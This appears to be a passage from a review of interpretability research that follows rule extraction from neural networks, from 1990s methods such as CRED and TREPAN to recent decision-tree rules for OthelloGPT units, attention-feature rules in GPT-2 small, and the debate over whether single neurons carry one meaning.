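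Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees to identify these neurons. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million weights, trained on random games of the board game Othello. Given a list of moves, it predicts which moves are legal next with over 99% accuracy. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own.

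Singh and colleagues grew a tree for each hidden unit to predict its activation from the state of the board, using 6,000 games and at most four tests per path. The trees could test whether a square is empty or has the player's or the opponent's disc, which move came last, and which discs it flipped. Every path that leads to a high activation becomes a conjunctive rule. One rule might be "C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is the player's", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

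In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units. They did better than both RIPPER, a classic rule-learning program, and weighted sums of a few board features.

CRED had also grown trees for individual hidden units, but its trees tested the network's own inputs. OthelloGPT's inputs are moves, and rules about the order of moves would be long and hard to follow. Singh and colleagues could use the board instead because earlier research had found that simple linear tests on the activations reveal the contents of each square. The resulting rules are easy to read, but the method relies on people already knowing which concepts the network uses, since the trees can't find concepts they weren't given.

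Singh and colleagues also checked the rules by changing the network. They replaced the well-described units with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same units instead made its predictions much less accurate.

In a more specific test, they switched off the units whose rules matched one line that makes a move legal. The move should then become less likely when it is legal along that line, but not when it is legal along a different one:

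| Effect on the legal move | Matching line | Different line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

These results support the rules, but the effect is modest. On the matching line, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases, so other parts of the network must also help predict it. The table leaves out the 12 squares around the four starting discs, which Singh and colleagues excluded after finding weaker results there. With all 60 squares included, the figures in the last row become 5.8% and 1.5%.

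### Rules for attention

Transformers also have attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues extracted rules for these layers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025). Their rules describe "features" that come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of many features, with only a few active at a time.

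They looked for three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one word follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If".
- An absence rule suppresses a feature when a certain word is present.
- A counting rule depends on how often a word appears.

Absence rules arise because the shares of attention given to earlier words must add up to 1. Each word's share is proportional to exp(score). One feature in GPT-2 small is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but is less active if the text also contains "twitter". If "://" has a score of 2 and eight other words each have a score of 0, the share of "://" is 7.4/(7.4 + 8), or 48%. If "twitter", with a score of 3, replaces one of the other words, the share falls to 21%.

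An absence rule has the same function as a negated condition such as "not-x5" in the rules of the 1990s. Someone who looks only at texts that strongly activate the feature can easily miss the rule, because those texts tend not to contain the suppressing word. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding such words to the start of texts, and each added copy lowered the average activation further. In different places, they give the share of features with a suppressing word as over a quarter, over a third and a majority.

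About 100 skip-gram rules each were enough to describe most features well, although the rules worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all. The method also needs too many rules. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 attention heads, the separate parts of its attention layers, and that sample alone would need 1.44 million rules.

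### Does a single unit have a meaning?

Friedman and colleagues used features because many researchers thought that single units, usually called neurons, responded to too many unrelated things to interpret. For example, a well-known unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores unrelated concepts in the same units. If so, a rule for when one unit turns on would describe an arbitrary mixture of concepts, and decompositional methods would be starting from the wrong parts of the network.

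In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped find the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misread. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each unit's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found 1.7% of units interpretable.

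Cammarata argues that most of the apparent mixing comes from a unit gradually extending to related cases. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this counts as one function or several is partly a matter of judgement, and Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on that judgement.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what units add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One unit in a Llama model responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or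 less.

This doesn't directly confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a unit could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. But it suggests a weakness in earlier rules for single units, which mostly described when a unit turns on. Such a rule for the "John" unit would be a strange list of topics, although the unit's effect is simple.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested practical uses. Single units usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

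Even if every unit is readable, there may be too many to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's main hidden units, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many units 23 models needed to keep the rise in error within the same limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but more units in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per word or part of a word.

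A full explanation of one prediction could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of units. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many units, although most of them represent related concepts. If the recent findings hold up, the decompositional researchers were right to expect meaning in single units, but combining those units into an explanation short enough to read is still as hard as it was for them.

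### Influence and rediscovery

Some of the recent work clearly draws on earlier rule extraction. DeepRED extends CRED, and Lal and Mithal discuss Fu's KT, Thrun's validity interval analysis and TREPAN. Wu and colleagues use Craven and Shavlik's definition of fidelity, but say tree regularisation goes further than Craven and Shavlik's work because it changes the network as well as copying it. They also say that, to their knowledge, no one had previously trained deep networks specifically for simple decision boundaries. The general aim was older, since RuleNet and NeuroRule had already changed networks to make their rules shorter.

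Friedman and colleagues cite the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues and a 2005 review of extraction from recurrent networks, but they took little from the earlier field's methods. Their skip-gram rules come from 2021 research on transformers. They also argue that attention can produce patterns that finite automata can't describe, which is a good reason not to simply reuse the older methods for recurrent networks.

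Other papers resemble the earlier extraction work but show no sign of its influence. Aytekin cites Sethi's 1990 paper on turning trees into networks, but none of the 1990s work on extracting rules or trees. Singh and colleagues describe their trees as an extension of a 2024 study of OthelloGPT, so the similarity to CRED could be a coincidence.

The idea that units mix concepts also predates the current debate, since it appears in Craven's 1996 thesis. Superposition later added an explanation. Tigges and colleagues begin their short history of interpreting single units in 2012, which is reasonable for deep networks but leaves out earlier work on smaller ones.

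*A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024), a chapter written for a university course, discusses decision trees from the 1980s and a 1986 study that examined a trained network's weights, then moves to the success of deep networks in 2012 without mentioning rule extraction. Bau leaves the development of methods for explaining trained networks to a later chapter, which may partly explain the omission. But the chapter also describes exploring a system after training as foreign to how computer scientists usually worked, although the computer scientists Gallant, Towell, Shavlik and Craven were doing this between 1988 and 1996.
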